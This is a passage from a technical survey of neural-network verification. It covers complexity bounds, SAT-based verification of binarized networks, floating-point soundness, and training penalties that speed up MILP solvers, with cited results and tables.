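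With this tolerance, verifying networks with smooth activations is in the same complexity class as verifying ReLU networks. Bournez and colleagues proved that δ-robust verification is NP-complete for networks with six neurons per layer and tanh, sigmoid, GELU or most other common activations. The distinction between smooth activations and ReLU remains in practical tools. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), PyRAT's developers describe the verifier as complete for ReLU-based networks, although it also accepts sigmoid and softmax.

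### Width, depth and input dimension

A ReLU network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has at most about n^(h·d) linear pieces, and Froese and colleagues use the same expression for the time needed to list them. Width is in the base, while depth and input dimension are in the exponent. For a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the expression equals 10,000. Doubling that network's width raises it to 40,000, while keeping the width at 100 and adding either a second hidden layer or two more inputs raises it to 100 million.

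Input dimension matters because each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary. With two inputs the boundaries are lines, and 100 neurons cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions. Those neurons have about 10^30 combinations of on and off, but nearly all of them are impossible. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives both limits for m neurons and d inputs, roughly m^d from the geometry and 2^m from the combinations. For an MNIST image, which has 784 inputs, the geometric limit is far too large to help.

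Narrow networks are still hard to verify if they can be deep. Bournez and colleagues study a network of width 4 that repeatedly receives its own output, as can happen when a neural controller steers a system over many time steps. Deciding whether the system can reach a given region is NP-complete if the number of steps is at most proportional to the size of the problem description. If the number of steps can be exponential in that size, the problem is NEXP-complete, which is much harder. With no limit on the steps, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every case.

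Splitting the input region is practical for control networks because they often have only a few inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. For each box of inputs, the verifier computes a linear lower bound a·x + b on the quantity that must be positive. If the bound is positive throughout the box, the verifier discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two, usually along the input that affects the bound most, which is the one with the largest |aᵢ|·(uᵢ − lᵢ). Smaller boxes tighten the relaxations and stabilise ReLUs. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

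Splitting each input's range in half once produces 32 boxes for a network with five inputs and about 10^236 for an MNIST image. When a network has few enough inputs to make input splitting feasible, the choice of activation matters less, because smaller boxes tighten the relaxation of a sine or a sigmoid too. Verifying control properties often requires input splitting anyway, since these properties combine the network with equations of motion.

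Some of these properties also involve the network's derivatives, for which a ReLU-like activation can be worse than a smooth one. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds the derivative of an unstable leaky ReLU between α and 1. This interval doesn't shrink with the box as long as the neuron can switch inside it. A sigmoid's derivative is continuous, so its bounds tighten as the box shrinks.

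### Small and large networks compared

Tjeng and colleagues' 2017 MILP study, described earlier, showed that for image classifiers the number of unstable ReLUs predicts verification time better than total network size does. The verifier averaged 15 seconds per image at ε = 8/255 on their largest example, a CIFAR-10 residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, and reached the 1,200-second limit on only 0.31% of images. A small convolutional network with about 6,200 ReLUs took 22 seconds at ε = 2/255. However, the large network misclassified 73% of test images, much like the residual network of the same size mentioned earlier.

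Their MNIST results are a fairer test because the small and large networks had the same certified training. At ε = 0.3, the large network had slightly higher standard accuracy (88.8% against 88.6%). With a generous time limit, it also had higher verified accuracy (75.8% against 74.2%), but verification was 19 times slower, taking 99 seconds per image instead of 5.

Xiao and colleagues found a much larger penalty in 2018, using RS loss and a 120-second limit. At ε = 0.3, their large MNIST network had a verified accuracy of 59.60%, compared with 80.68% for the small one, although it had higher standard accuracy (97.5% against 97.3%) and higher accuracy under PGD attack (93.3% against 92.1%). The large network had two and a half times as many unstable ReLUs, and its mean search time was 37 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the small one.

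The large networks were trained with naive interval bounds and these small ones with the improved version, so they differed in more than size. The small networks trained with naive bounds are a better comparison. The table gives verified accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the share of images the verifier left undecided on the large network.

| Dataset and ε | Small, improved bounds | Small, naive bounds | Large, naive bounds | Large, undecided |
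|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.33 | 94.32 | 95.60 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 89.79 | 85.54 | 89.10 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 80.68 | 76.70 | 59.60 | 24.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.93 | 44.44 | 41.40 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.27 | 18.90 | 19.80 | 5.4 |

With the same kind of bounds, the large network did better in three of the five settings, though its lead in the last row is under one point and was measured on only 1,000 images. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, it was still 17 points behind. This gap is due to the undecided images, since proving all of them robust would have raised its verified accuracy to 83.7%. A larger network is therefore a reasonable choice as long as the verifier can still finish on it.

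### Designs with provably easy verification

A network with no activation functions is the easiest to verify. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that checking it reduces to linear programming, which takes polynomial time. But such a network computes a single linear function, however many layers it has. The polynomial-time guarantee also assumes that the weights are known exactly. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that, regardless of the activation function, verification becomes hard if the property must hold for a range of weights, because unknown weights multiply unknown activations, which makes the problem nonlinear.

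Input-convex networks keep their ReLUs but allow only non-negative weights after the first layer. Their output is then a convex function of the input, which means that it curves only upwards. Take

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(−x) − 0.2

for x between −1 and 1. Both neurons are unstable, and IBP gives only y ≥ −0.2. A linear program can replace the ReLUs with variables v₁ and v₂, where v₁ ≥ 0, v₁ ≥ x + 0.5, v₂ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ −x. Adding the second and fourth constraints gives v₁ + v₂ ≥ 0.5, so y is at least 0.3, which is the true minimum. The relaxation is exact because minimising y pushes v₁ and v₂ down onto the real ReLU outputs. The same argument works for any number of layers, without a single 0/1 variable.

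This works in only one direction. Proving that y stays below a limit requires finding its maximum. A convex function reaches its maximum over a box at one of the corners, and a box with d inputs has 2^d of them. The method doesn't cover ordinary robustness either, because the difference between two convex scores is generally not convex. A two-class network that decides by the sign of y could have easy proofs for images in the positive class and hard ones for images in the negative class.

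The network also loses expressive power. A convex output is negative only within a single convex region, so this classifier couldn't assign two separate clusters to its negative class while keeping the space between them positive. Froese and colleagues note that input-convex networks are strictly more expressive with maxout units than with ReLUs. Minimising the output of a maxout network needs no 0/1 variables either, because the linear program only has to keep each unit's output at least as large as each of its pieces.

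Requiring non-negative weights in every layer, including the first, makes a ReLU network monotone, meaning its output never falls when an input rises. Evaluating the network at the lowest and highest corners of an input box therefore gives the exact output range, so two forward passes replace the search. However, the network can't learn any relationship in which raising an input lowers the output. The mixed-monotone networks described earlier can, but evaluating them at the corners gives bounds that may not be exact.

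## Are networks with one-bit weights and activations easier to verify exactly?

A binarized neural network (BNN) has weights of −1 or 1 and activations of 0 or 1. Engineers use BNNs on small devices because the networks need little memory and energy. A BNN can also be written exactly as a logical formula. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a formula, can then verify the network.

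Binarization alone doesn't make verification fast. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) noted that existing BNN verifiers scaled even worse than verifiers for real-valued networks. They then trained BNNs that a solver could verify in milliseconds, though these were usually less accurate than real-valued networks.

### A neuron as a counting rule

A BNN neuron adds up its weighted inputs, applies batch normalisation, and outputs 1 if the result is at least zero. Take a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1 whose batch normalisation amounts to subtracting 0.3. It is on if

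x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0.3.

If ¬x₂ is the opposite of x₂, then −x₂ = ¬x₂ − 1, and the condition becomes x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.3. The left side is a whole number, so rounding the threshold up to 2 doesn't change the neuron's output. The neuron is therefore on when at least two of its three inputs agree with their weights, where an input agrees if it is 1 and its weight is 1, or if it is 0 and its weight is −1.

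SAT solvers usually work with clauses, which are lists of conditions of which at least one must hold. If y is the neuron's output, six clauses define it:

- If two inputs agree, y is on: (¬x₁ or x₂ or y), (¬x₁ or ¬x₃ or y), (x₂ or ¬x₃ or y).
- If y is on, at most one input disagrees: (¬y or x₁ or ¬x₂), (¬y or x₁ or x₃), (¬y or ¬x₂ or x₃).

Listing every combination like this is impossible for wide neurons. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, it would take about 2 × 10^29 clauses. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, used a sequential counter instead. It adds a variable r(i, j) that is true if at least j of the first i inputs agree:

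r(i, j) = r(i−1, j) or (input i agrees and r(i−1, j−1)).

A neuron with n inputs and threshold k then needs about n·k extra variables, or 5,000 in this case.

### How a SAT solver decides a property

For a robustness query, the formula combines the allowed inputs, the network, and the condition that the network outputs a wrong label. An assignment that satisfies the formula is a counterexample. If none exists, the network is robust on those inputs.

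Suppose we want to verify that the neuron above is on whenever x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The solver looks for a violation, so it sets y = 0. This makes every part of the first clause false, which proves the property without trying either value of x₃. If the region fixes only x₁ = 1, the first clause forces x₂ = 1 and the second forces x₃ = 0, which gives a counterexample.

When no clause forces a value, the solver guesses one. If the guess leads to a contradiction, the solver finds which guesses caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

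In their 2018 experiments, Narodytska and colleagues used a network with 500 hidden neurons and 95.7% accuracy on MNIST. With a limit of 300 seconds, the SAT solver Glucose decided robustness for 180 of 200 correctly classified images at a radius of one brightness level, and an integer-programming solver did so for 130. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses across three versions of MNIST.

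Many of the decided cases were counterexamples. On digits with photographic backgrounds, the solver decided 191 images at a radius of one level, proving 138 robust and finding counterexamples for the other 53. At a radius of five levels, it decided 104 images, proving only three robust and finding counterexamples for the other 101.

### Sparse weights and stable signs

*In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) identifies two features of BNNs that slow SAT solvers down. An ordinary BNN has no zero weights, so every neuron has to count all its inputs. The solver also can't infer much while a neuron's output is unknown. In the example, x₁ = 0 means the other two inputs must agree if y is on, but implies nothing about them if y is unknown.

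To make the network sparse, they allowed weights to be zero as well. Training keeps a real-valued copy of each weight and sets the weight to zero whenever the copy's magnitude is below a threshold. To encourage stable neurons, whose sign function always gives the same output, they applied RS loss to the bounds on each neuron's value before the sign function. Stability helps more here than in a ReLU network because a stable BNN neuron outputs a constant and drops out of the formula, while an always-on ReLU still passes on a varying value.

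The table shows their MNIST networks, which have hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. The formula sizes are averages at a radius of five brightness levels.

| Training | Standard accuracy (%) | Non-zero parameters | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BNN | 96.5 | 623,000 | – | – |
| Sparse | 96.4 | 32,000 | 63,000 | 224,000 |
| Sparse, RS loss | 95.9 | 32,000 | 42,000 | 146,000 |
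| Sparse, ℓ1 penalty | 96.0 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Sparse, ℓ1 penalty, RS loss | 95.2 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 33,000 |

Narodytska and colleagues couldn't solve any verification problems on the ordinary BNNs because every attempt ran out of time or memory. With sparse weights, the SAT solver Glucose solved at least 95% of the problems within 100 seconds in all but one setting. Sparsity barely reduced accuracy on MNIST and raised it on the two harder datasets.

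RS loss made the solver another three to six times faster, but some of the speedup may come from the network becoming less robust. At a radius of five levels, the solver found counterexamples for 13 of 100 MNIST images on the sparse network with an ℓ1 penalty, and for 43 after adding RS loss. The formula also grew in that case, so a smaller encoding can't explain the speedup there.

### A solver that counts

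Jia and Rinard changed both the solver and the training. Their solver, MiniSatCS, handles counting rules directly instead of translating them into clauses. For each neuron, it keeps a running total of the inputs known to be true or false. It infers the output once enough inputs are known, and the remaining inputs once the output and enough inputs are known.

On a small convolutional MNIST network, MiniSatCS took 0.002 seconds per image, while MiniSat, the solver it extends, took 2.2 seconds with sequential counters. Across all tests, MiniSatCS was on average between 1.35 and 5,105 times faster than the other solvers.

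They also simplified the inputs by rounding each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step. The step is slightly larger than twice the largest perturbation radius, so a perturbed pixel can take at most two values and needs at most one true-or-false variable. On MNIST, where pixels range from 0 to 1, the step is 0.61. A black pixel still rounds to zero after a change of 0.3, so it needs no variable. Most of an MNIST image is black, so the rounding removes much of the solver's search.

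### Why sparsity should be even

Setting small weights to zero tends to leave convolutional layers dense. Jia and Rinard's alternative, BinMask, trains a separate mask for each weight. The mask determines whether the weight is zero, and the weight itself determines only the sign. The table compares the two methods on the small MNIST network, trained without adversarial examples and verified on 40 images at ε = 0.1 with a one-hour limit.

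| | Small weights set to zero | BinMask |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights overall | 81% | 84% |
| Zero weights in layers 1 to 4 | 16%, 40%, 84%, 36% | 91%, 90%, 83%, 92% |
| Standard accuracy | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Mean solve time | 756 s | 0.002 s |

Overall sparsity is misleading because convolutional layers reuse their weights. The second layer has only 8,192 weights but applies each at 49 positions, which gives about 400,000 terms in the counting rules. The third layer is fully connected, so its 156,800 weights give one term each. BinMask leaves about 40,000 terms in the second layer, while the other method leaves about 240,000.

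The 756-second mean overstates the typical difference in solve time because it comes mostly from timeouts on 15% of the images. The median was 4.3 seconds. The networks also differed in robustness, with the solver proving 52% of the images robust for BinMask and none for the other method. On CIFAR-10, the gap in solve time was smaller (0.003 seconds against 0.267), and accuracy was nearly equal.

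### Why low thresholds help

Even sparsity wasn't enough for a BNN with the layout of Xiao and colleagues' large network. After adversarial training on MNIST, 65% of the images still timed out at one hour. Its neurons had high thresholds, so Jia and Rinard added a penalty

η·max(b − 5, 0)

for each neuron, where b is the threshold in a rule of the form "at most b of these inputs are true", and η sets the strength. Any counting rule can be rewritten in this form. The solve times below are means over 40 images.

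| Dataset and ε | η | Mean threshold | Solve time (s) | Standard accuracy (%) | Verified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 | 98.9 | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.00001 | 4.3 | 33 | 97.4 | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 | 97.0 | 69.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 | 123.8 | 206 | 53.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.00001 | 3.1 | 0.010 | 40.8 | 19.3 |
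| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0001 | 2.7 | 0.009 | 38.8 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0005 | 2.1 | 0.009 | 35.2 | 20.1 |

A low threshold lets the solver infer outputs sooner. Under the rule "at most 3 of 100 inputs are true", four true inputs settle the output, while "at most 50 of 100" can take 51. A low threshold also makes the output more predictable. If each input is equally likely to be true or false, the first rule almost never holds and the second holds about half the time. For solvers that use sequential counters, a low threshold also shrinks the formula.

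A few high thresholds can undo the benefit. Combining the penalty with the older way of zeroing weights gave an MNIST network with a mean threshold of 4.3 but a maximum of 146, and the mean solve time was 886 seconds. With BinMask instead, the mean threshold was 3.8 and the maximum 22, and solving took 0.66 seconds.

The loss in accuracy is modest on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, even the weakest penalty lowered standard accuracy by 13 points, though it raised accuracy under PGD attack from 15% to 27%. Stronger penalties lowered standard accuracy further without a useful gain in speed.

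### Comparison with real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard compared their BNNs with real-valued networks of the same layouts that Xiao and colleagues had trained with RS loss in 2018. The time limit was 120 seconds per image. Each cell gives the BNN's result first and the real-valued network's second. Times include building the formula or MILP.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Verified accuracy (%) | Time per image (s) |
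|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 97.4, 98.7 | 89.3, 94.3 | 0.016, 5.5 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 97.5, 99.0 | 91.7, 95.6 | 0.11, 157 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 94.3, 97.3 | 66.4, 80.7 | 0.015, 7.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 96.4, 97.5 | 77.6, 59.6 | 0.12, 204 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 46.6, 61.1 | 26.1, 45.9 | 0.027, 66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 47.4, 61.4 | 30.5, 41.4 | 0.18, 366 |
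| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 37.8, 40.5 | 18.9, 20.3 | 0.033, 61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 35.0, 42.8 | 22.6, 19.8 | 0.18, 422 |

The BNNs were between 338 and 2,441 times faster to verify, and none of them timed out. Much of the speedup comes from a simpler setup, because encoding a BNN takes one pass over its weights, while the MILP verifier has to compute new bounds for every image. The figures for the real-valued networks come from Xiao and colleagues' paper, so the hardware differed. They also predate α,β-CROWN, so the gap may be much smaller with a current verifier.

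The BNN's verified accuracy was lower than the real-valued network's in six of the eight rows, and by more than ten points in three of them, so Jia and Rinard are generous in describing it as comparable in most cases. The BNN's clearest advantage, on the large MNIST network at ε = 0.3, came largely from timeouts on the real-valued network.

Standard accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower on MNIST and 3 to 15 points lower on CIFAR-10. Much of the drop in the large CIFAR-10 networks comes from the threshold penalty rather than binarization.

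The results also show that attacks on BNNs can be unreliable. The small MNIST network at ε = 0.3 had 80.7% accuracy under PGD attack but only 66.4% verified accuracy. Because no query timed out, the 14-point gap consists entirely of inputs with counterexamples that PGD failed to find. The sign function's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has to use a substitute gradient.

### Proofs that another program can check

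A solver with a bug can wrongly report that a network is robust. Ordinary SAT solvers guard against this by writing out a proof, which a separate, simpler program checks. Standard proof formats don't support counting rules, so nobody could check MiniSatCS's results this way.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) extended a solver and a proof format to cover these rules. In the earlier three-input neuron, if y is off, at most one input agrees, so x₁ and x₃ can't both be 1, and the solver records the clause (¬x₁ or ¬x₃). The checker tests this clause by assuming that x₁ and x₃ are both 1. Two inputs then agree, so y must be on. This contradicts y being off, so the checker accepts the clause. Yang and colleagues formally verified the checker down to its machine code.

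They tested the system on 960 robustness queries for BNNs, of which 125 had no counterexample and so needed a proof. With 500 seconds each for solving and checking, they obtained checked proofs for 124 of them. Translating the counting rules into clauses instead gave only 77 checked proofs. The new solver was also about twice as fast as MiniSatCS. While developing the system, they found a bug in their solver that caused wrong inferences and would have been hard to detect with ordinary testing.

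Since most of the queries had counterexamples, it can be more useful to estimate how many counterexamples each query has. Yang and colleagues produced checked estimates for 827 of the 960 queries, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. Each estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number.

### Networks of logic gates

Logic-gate networks do no counting in their hidden layers. Each neuron is a gate with two inputs, such as AND or XOR, and the connections are random and fixed. During training, each neuron learns a weighted mixture of the 16 possible gates, which is then replaced with a single gate. An AND gate needs only three clauses and an XOR gate four. The output still requires counting, because a label's score is the number of its output gates that are on.

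In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked a fairness property over all possible inputs instead of only those near a particular input. The property requires that changing only a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, never changes a prediction whose confidence exceeds some threshold. They searched for the lowest threshold at which the property holds.

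The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and classified small tables of personal data. The SAT solver Kissat finished within eight hours on all of them except the German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. The German Credit dataset has 16 features, while the others have seven to nine. These results don't show whether the approach would work for exact verification of image classifiers as large as Jia and Rinard's.

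### Do fewer bits always help?

Networks with one-bit weights and activations (BNNs) are not easier to verify in the worst case. Take any logical formula that joins three-part clauses with AND. A BNN neuron can compute one clause by turning on when at least one of its three inputs matches the clause, and an output neuron that turns on only when all of these neurons are on computes the whole formula. Deciding whether the output can be on is then the same as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, which is NP-complete. This holds even though each hidden neuron has only three non-zero weights and a threshold of one. So sparsity and low thresholds make trained networks easier to verify, but they don't guarantee that verification will be easy.

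Quantised networks, which store numbers in a limited number of bits, are no easier to verify in general. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove that verification remains NP-complete for networks with a fixed number format. They note that restricting a problem to discrete values often makes it harder, as it does when a linear program becomes a mixed-integer linear program.

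*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete, and attributed the extra difficulty to quantisation. Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute it to the properties being verified, which could refer to individual bits and were not limited to linear inequalities. But their own theorem shows that verifying even these properties is NP-complete when the number format is fixed, so the way the format is specified also matters. If the bit width is a separate input, a seven-digit number can specify a width of a million bits.

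### Whole numbers and floating-point errors

Most verifiers ignore floating-point rounding, even though rounding can make the result of a calculation depend on the order of its operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which equals 1 in exact arithmetic. In double precision, it gives 1 if the subtraction is done first, but 0 if the addition is done first, because 2^53 + 1 is rounded to 2^53.

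Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The activation x/(1 + |x|) never decreases as x grows, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

Such errors can invalidate a proof of robustness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard constructed adversarial images for networks that a verifier had declared robust. Checking the network's actual code would avoid the mismatch, but current tools can't yet do this reliably. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 neural-network programs, and on average the tools gave a correct answer for 11% and a wrong one for 3%.

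Counting avoids the problem because adding ones and zeros gives the same whole number in any order. Jia and Rinard extended this to the last layer by giving all labels the same batch-normalisation scale, so that two scores can also be compared by counting. This didn't reduce accuracy in their test on CIFAR-10.

The deployed program still has to use the same whole-number thresholds as the verifier. If it computes batch normalisation in floating point instead, rounding could flip the output of a neuron whose normalised value is almost zero. The program also has to round pixels the same way as the verifier, since a pixel close to a rounding boundary could otherwise reach the network as a different value.

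## Can training tighten the relaxation that the solver uses?

A MILP solver for ReLU networks relies on a relaxation at every step of its search, unlike SAT solvers for binarized networks, which work without one. If the relaxation is loose, the MILP solver has to split more often before it can discard a subproblem, even when the number of unstable neurons stays the same.

The earlier example, y = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), has a relaxed minimum of −0.15 and a true minimum of 0.1. If the solver had only the bounds (−10, 10) for the second neuron instead of (−1, 1), the relaxation would allow that neuron to output 4.75 instead of 0.25 at x = −0.5, and the relaxed minimum would drop to −4.65. The network has two unstable neurons in both cases.

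In 2026 Tsay compared ordinary networks with networks trained to have a tight relaxation. Each network had three hidden layers of 25 neurons, and all 75 neurons were unstable in both kinds. To find the lowest output, Gurobi needed an average of 463 seconds and 1.6 million subproblems for the ordinary networks, but only 1.7 seconds and 3,400 subproblems for the networks trained to have a tight relaxation.

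### Networks inside optimisation problems

These networks are surrogates, meaning they approximate a function that is unknown or slow to compute. An engineer might train one on simulations of a reactor and then use a MILP solver to find the best operating conditions. Pham and colleagues list other uses, including chemotherapy, scholarship allocation and power grids.

The encoding is the same as in verification, so the same things slow the solver down. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) found that solve times were sensitive to the tightness of the bounds, and that the encoding was unsuitable for networks with thousands of hidden neurons. Solvers have improved since then, but *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as limited to fairly small networks with a few hidden layers.

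### Two penalties on the bounds

Tsay's bound-width penalty is the mean of u − l over all hidden neurons, where l and u are a neuron's lower and upper bounds from IBP. It resembles an ℓ1 penalty, because a neuron's width under IBP is the sum of its absolute weights, each multiplied by the width of the corresponding input's range. But while an ℓ1 penalty pushes every weight toward zero equally hard, the bound-width penalty pushes harder on weights whose inputs have wider ranges. If one input ranges over 10 units and another over 0.1, it pushes 100 times harder on the first input's weight. Its gradient also includes each weight's effect on the widths in later layers.

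Narrow bounds can still contain zero, so Tsay also proposes a stable-neuron penalty. It is the mean over hidden neurons of

min(max(0, −l), max(0, u)),

which is the distance from zero to the nearer bound, or zero if the neuron is stable. The table compares it with RS loss as the bias of a single neuron rises. "Slope" is the change in the loss per unit of bias.

| Bounds (l, u) | RS loss | Slope | Stable-neuron penalty | Slope |
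|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 20) | 1.00 | −0.000001 | 0.5 | −1 |
| (−0.2, 20.3) | 1.00 | −0.18 | 0.2 | −1 |
| (−0.05, 20.45) | 0.02 | −20 | 0.05 | −1 |
| (0.1, 20.6) | −1.00 | −0.18 | 0 | 0 |

RS loss barely pushes this neuron toward stability until it is nearly stable, then pushes very strongly. The stable-neuron penalty pushes steadily until the neuron is stable and then stops. It therefore doesn't encourage a safety margin as RS loss does, but a margin matters less here because the bounds already cover every input the solver will consider.

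### A penalty on the relaxation gap

Tsay's third penalty measures the looseness of the relaxation directly. For a training input x, let f(x) be the network's output and V(x) the lowest output that the relaxed constraints allow when the input is fixed at x. The gap is

f(x) − V(x).

The bounds l and u still cover the whole input box. If they covered only the point x, every neuron would be stable and the gap would be zero. In the small example, the gap is 0.25 at x = −0.5, 0.5 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1.

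The penalty averages the gap over a few training inputs per mini-batch, and Tsay found that one input can be enough. If the solver will maximise the output, training can penalise the gap above f(x) instead. For networks with several outputs, Tsay combines the outputs with random weights and penalises the gap of the combination.

A small gap at the training inputs doesn't guarantee a small gap for the whole problem, where the solver also chooses x. Here the gap is 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.25 for the whole problem.

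### Gradients from the linear program

Computing V(x) means solving a linear program, and training requires the rate at which its optimum changes with the weights. Linear-programming solvers already provide most of this information, because they return a dual variable for each constraint along with the solution. The dual variable is the rate at which the optimum changes as the constraint's constant changes.

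Write the constraint that defines neuron j's input as

zⱼ − Σ wⱼₖhₖ = bⱼ,

where hₖ is the output of neuron k in the previous layer. If νⱼ is the dual variable, then

∂V/∂bⱼ = νⱼ and ∂V/∂wⱼₖ = νⱼ·hₖ,

with hₖ taken from the relaxed solution. These formulas hold when the linear program has a unique, non-degenerate solution. Subtracting them from the ordinary gradient of f(x) gives the gradient of the gap.

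The solver runs outside the software that differentiates the network, so Tsay passes the gradient back through a stand-in:

P = Σ νⱼ·(Σ wⱼₖhₖ + bⱼ).

The software treats ν and h as constants, which gives P the derivatives above. It then replaces P's value with the true value V but keeps P's derivatives.

This gradient treats the bounds l and u as constants, although they also depend on the weights. In the small example at x = −0.5, this gives the gradient the wrong sign for one weight. The second neuron has weight 1 and bias 0, and its dual variable is −0.5. The formulas give the gap a slope of −0.25 with respect to the weight, so gradient descent would increase the weight. But increasing the weight to 1.1 widens the neuron's bounds to (−1.1, 1.1) and raises the gap from 0.25 to 0.275, so the true slope is +0.25.

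### What the proposition on combined penalties establishes

Tsay's remedy is to add the bound-width penalty. The full derivative of V has a direct part, which the gap penalty supplies, and an indirect part through the bounds:

Σ (∂V/∂l · dl/dθ + ∂V/∂u · du/dθ),

where θ stands for the weights and biases and the sum runs over neurons. The gradient of the total bound width is Σ (du/dθ − dl/dθ), which has the same form except that every bound counts equally. Tsay's proposition states that adding α times the bound width therefore approximates the full derivative, with one constant α in place of the many sensitivities ∂V/∂l and ∂V/∂u.

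In the example, the neuron's width is twice its weight, so the combined slope with respect to the weight is −0.25 + 2α. It has the right sign for any α above 0.125 and is exact at α = 0.25. Changing the bias moves both bounds by the same amount without changing the width, so the combined slope with respect to the bias is 0.5 for every α, while the true slope is 0.25. The proposition doesn't limit such errors, so experiments are needed to tell whether the combination helps.

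### Results on test functions

Tsay trained networks to imitate three standard functions of two variables, then gave Gurobi up to 1,800 seconds to find each network's lowest output. Ackley's function is the hardest of the three because it has many small dips around one deep minimum. The table gives mean results for networks trained on Ackley's function, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. The last column shows test error relative to training without a penalty, averaged over all three functions.

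| Penalty and weight | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Subproblems | Time (s) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 778 | over 2,500,000 | over 1,800 | 1 |
| ℓ1, 0.0001 | 123 | 89 | 1,752,605 | 1,304 | 32.9 |
| Bound width, 0.0001 | 99 | 8.5 | 486,829 | 470 | 0.8 |
| Bound width, 0.001 | 67 | 1.8 | 3,712 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Stable neuron, 0.0001 | 101 | 12.7 | 357,570 | 492 | 0.8 |
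| Stable neuron, 0.001 | 83 | 3.5 | 33,285 | 36 | 1.3 |
| Gap, 0.0001 | 125 | 0.02 | 601,896 | 592 | 0.9 |
| Gap, 0.001 | 125 | 0.00 | 59,792 | 74 | 2.2 |
| Bound width and gap, 0.0001 | 100 | 0.00 | 2,772 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Bound width and gap, 0.001 | 64 | 0.00 | 25 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

The combined penalty at the lower weight gave the best trade-off between search speed and error. It made the search at least 700 times faster and, on average, did not increase the error. The bound-width penalty alone also stabilised more neurons than the penalty designed to stabilise them.

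Tsay reports reductions in solve time of up to four orders of magnitude. Reductions that large come from the deep networks. Gurobi usually hit the time limit on those trained without a penalty, so the true reductions are larger than the measured ones by an unknown amount. Most of these reductions also needed a penalty weight above 0.0001, which raised the error of the five-layer networks. At 0.0001, the combined penalty cut solve time for the other two functions from over 1,800 seconds to about 0.6, a factor of at least 3,000. With two hidden layers, Gurobi took only 2 to 4 seconds on the ordinary networks, so there was little time to save.

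On a five-variable version of Ackley's function, training with a bound-width weight of 0.001 cut the solve time for networks with five layers of 50 neurons from over 1,800 seconds to 0.05 seconds. Tsay counts a result like this as a success if the minimum found is less than 5% worse than the ordinary network's. That test gives little information about accuracy away from the minimum.

The gap penalty was unreliable by itself. It left nearly every neuron unstable, and on the five-layer networks for Himmelblau's function, the easiest of the three functions, Gurobi explored 693,029 subproblems in 582 seconds although the gap was only 0.01. Increasing a penalty's weight didn't always help. On the largest Ackley networks trained with the combined penalty, Gurobi explored 155 subproblems at a weight of 0.0001, one at 0.001 and 18,290 at 0.01. With RS loss, most of the five-layer networks remained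 unsolved at every weight.

The penalties also slow training, by a factor of 1.4 to 3 for the two bound penalties and 4 to 11 for those that solve linear programs. For a five-layer network, the combined penalty at its lowest weight added about 1,000 seconds, and a single optimisation can save that much time. For a two-layer network, it added almost six minutes and saved a few seconds per solve, so it would take roughly a hundred solves to make up the extra training time.

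### A planning problem with many outputs

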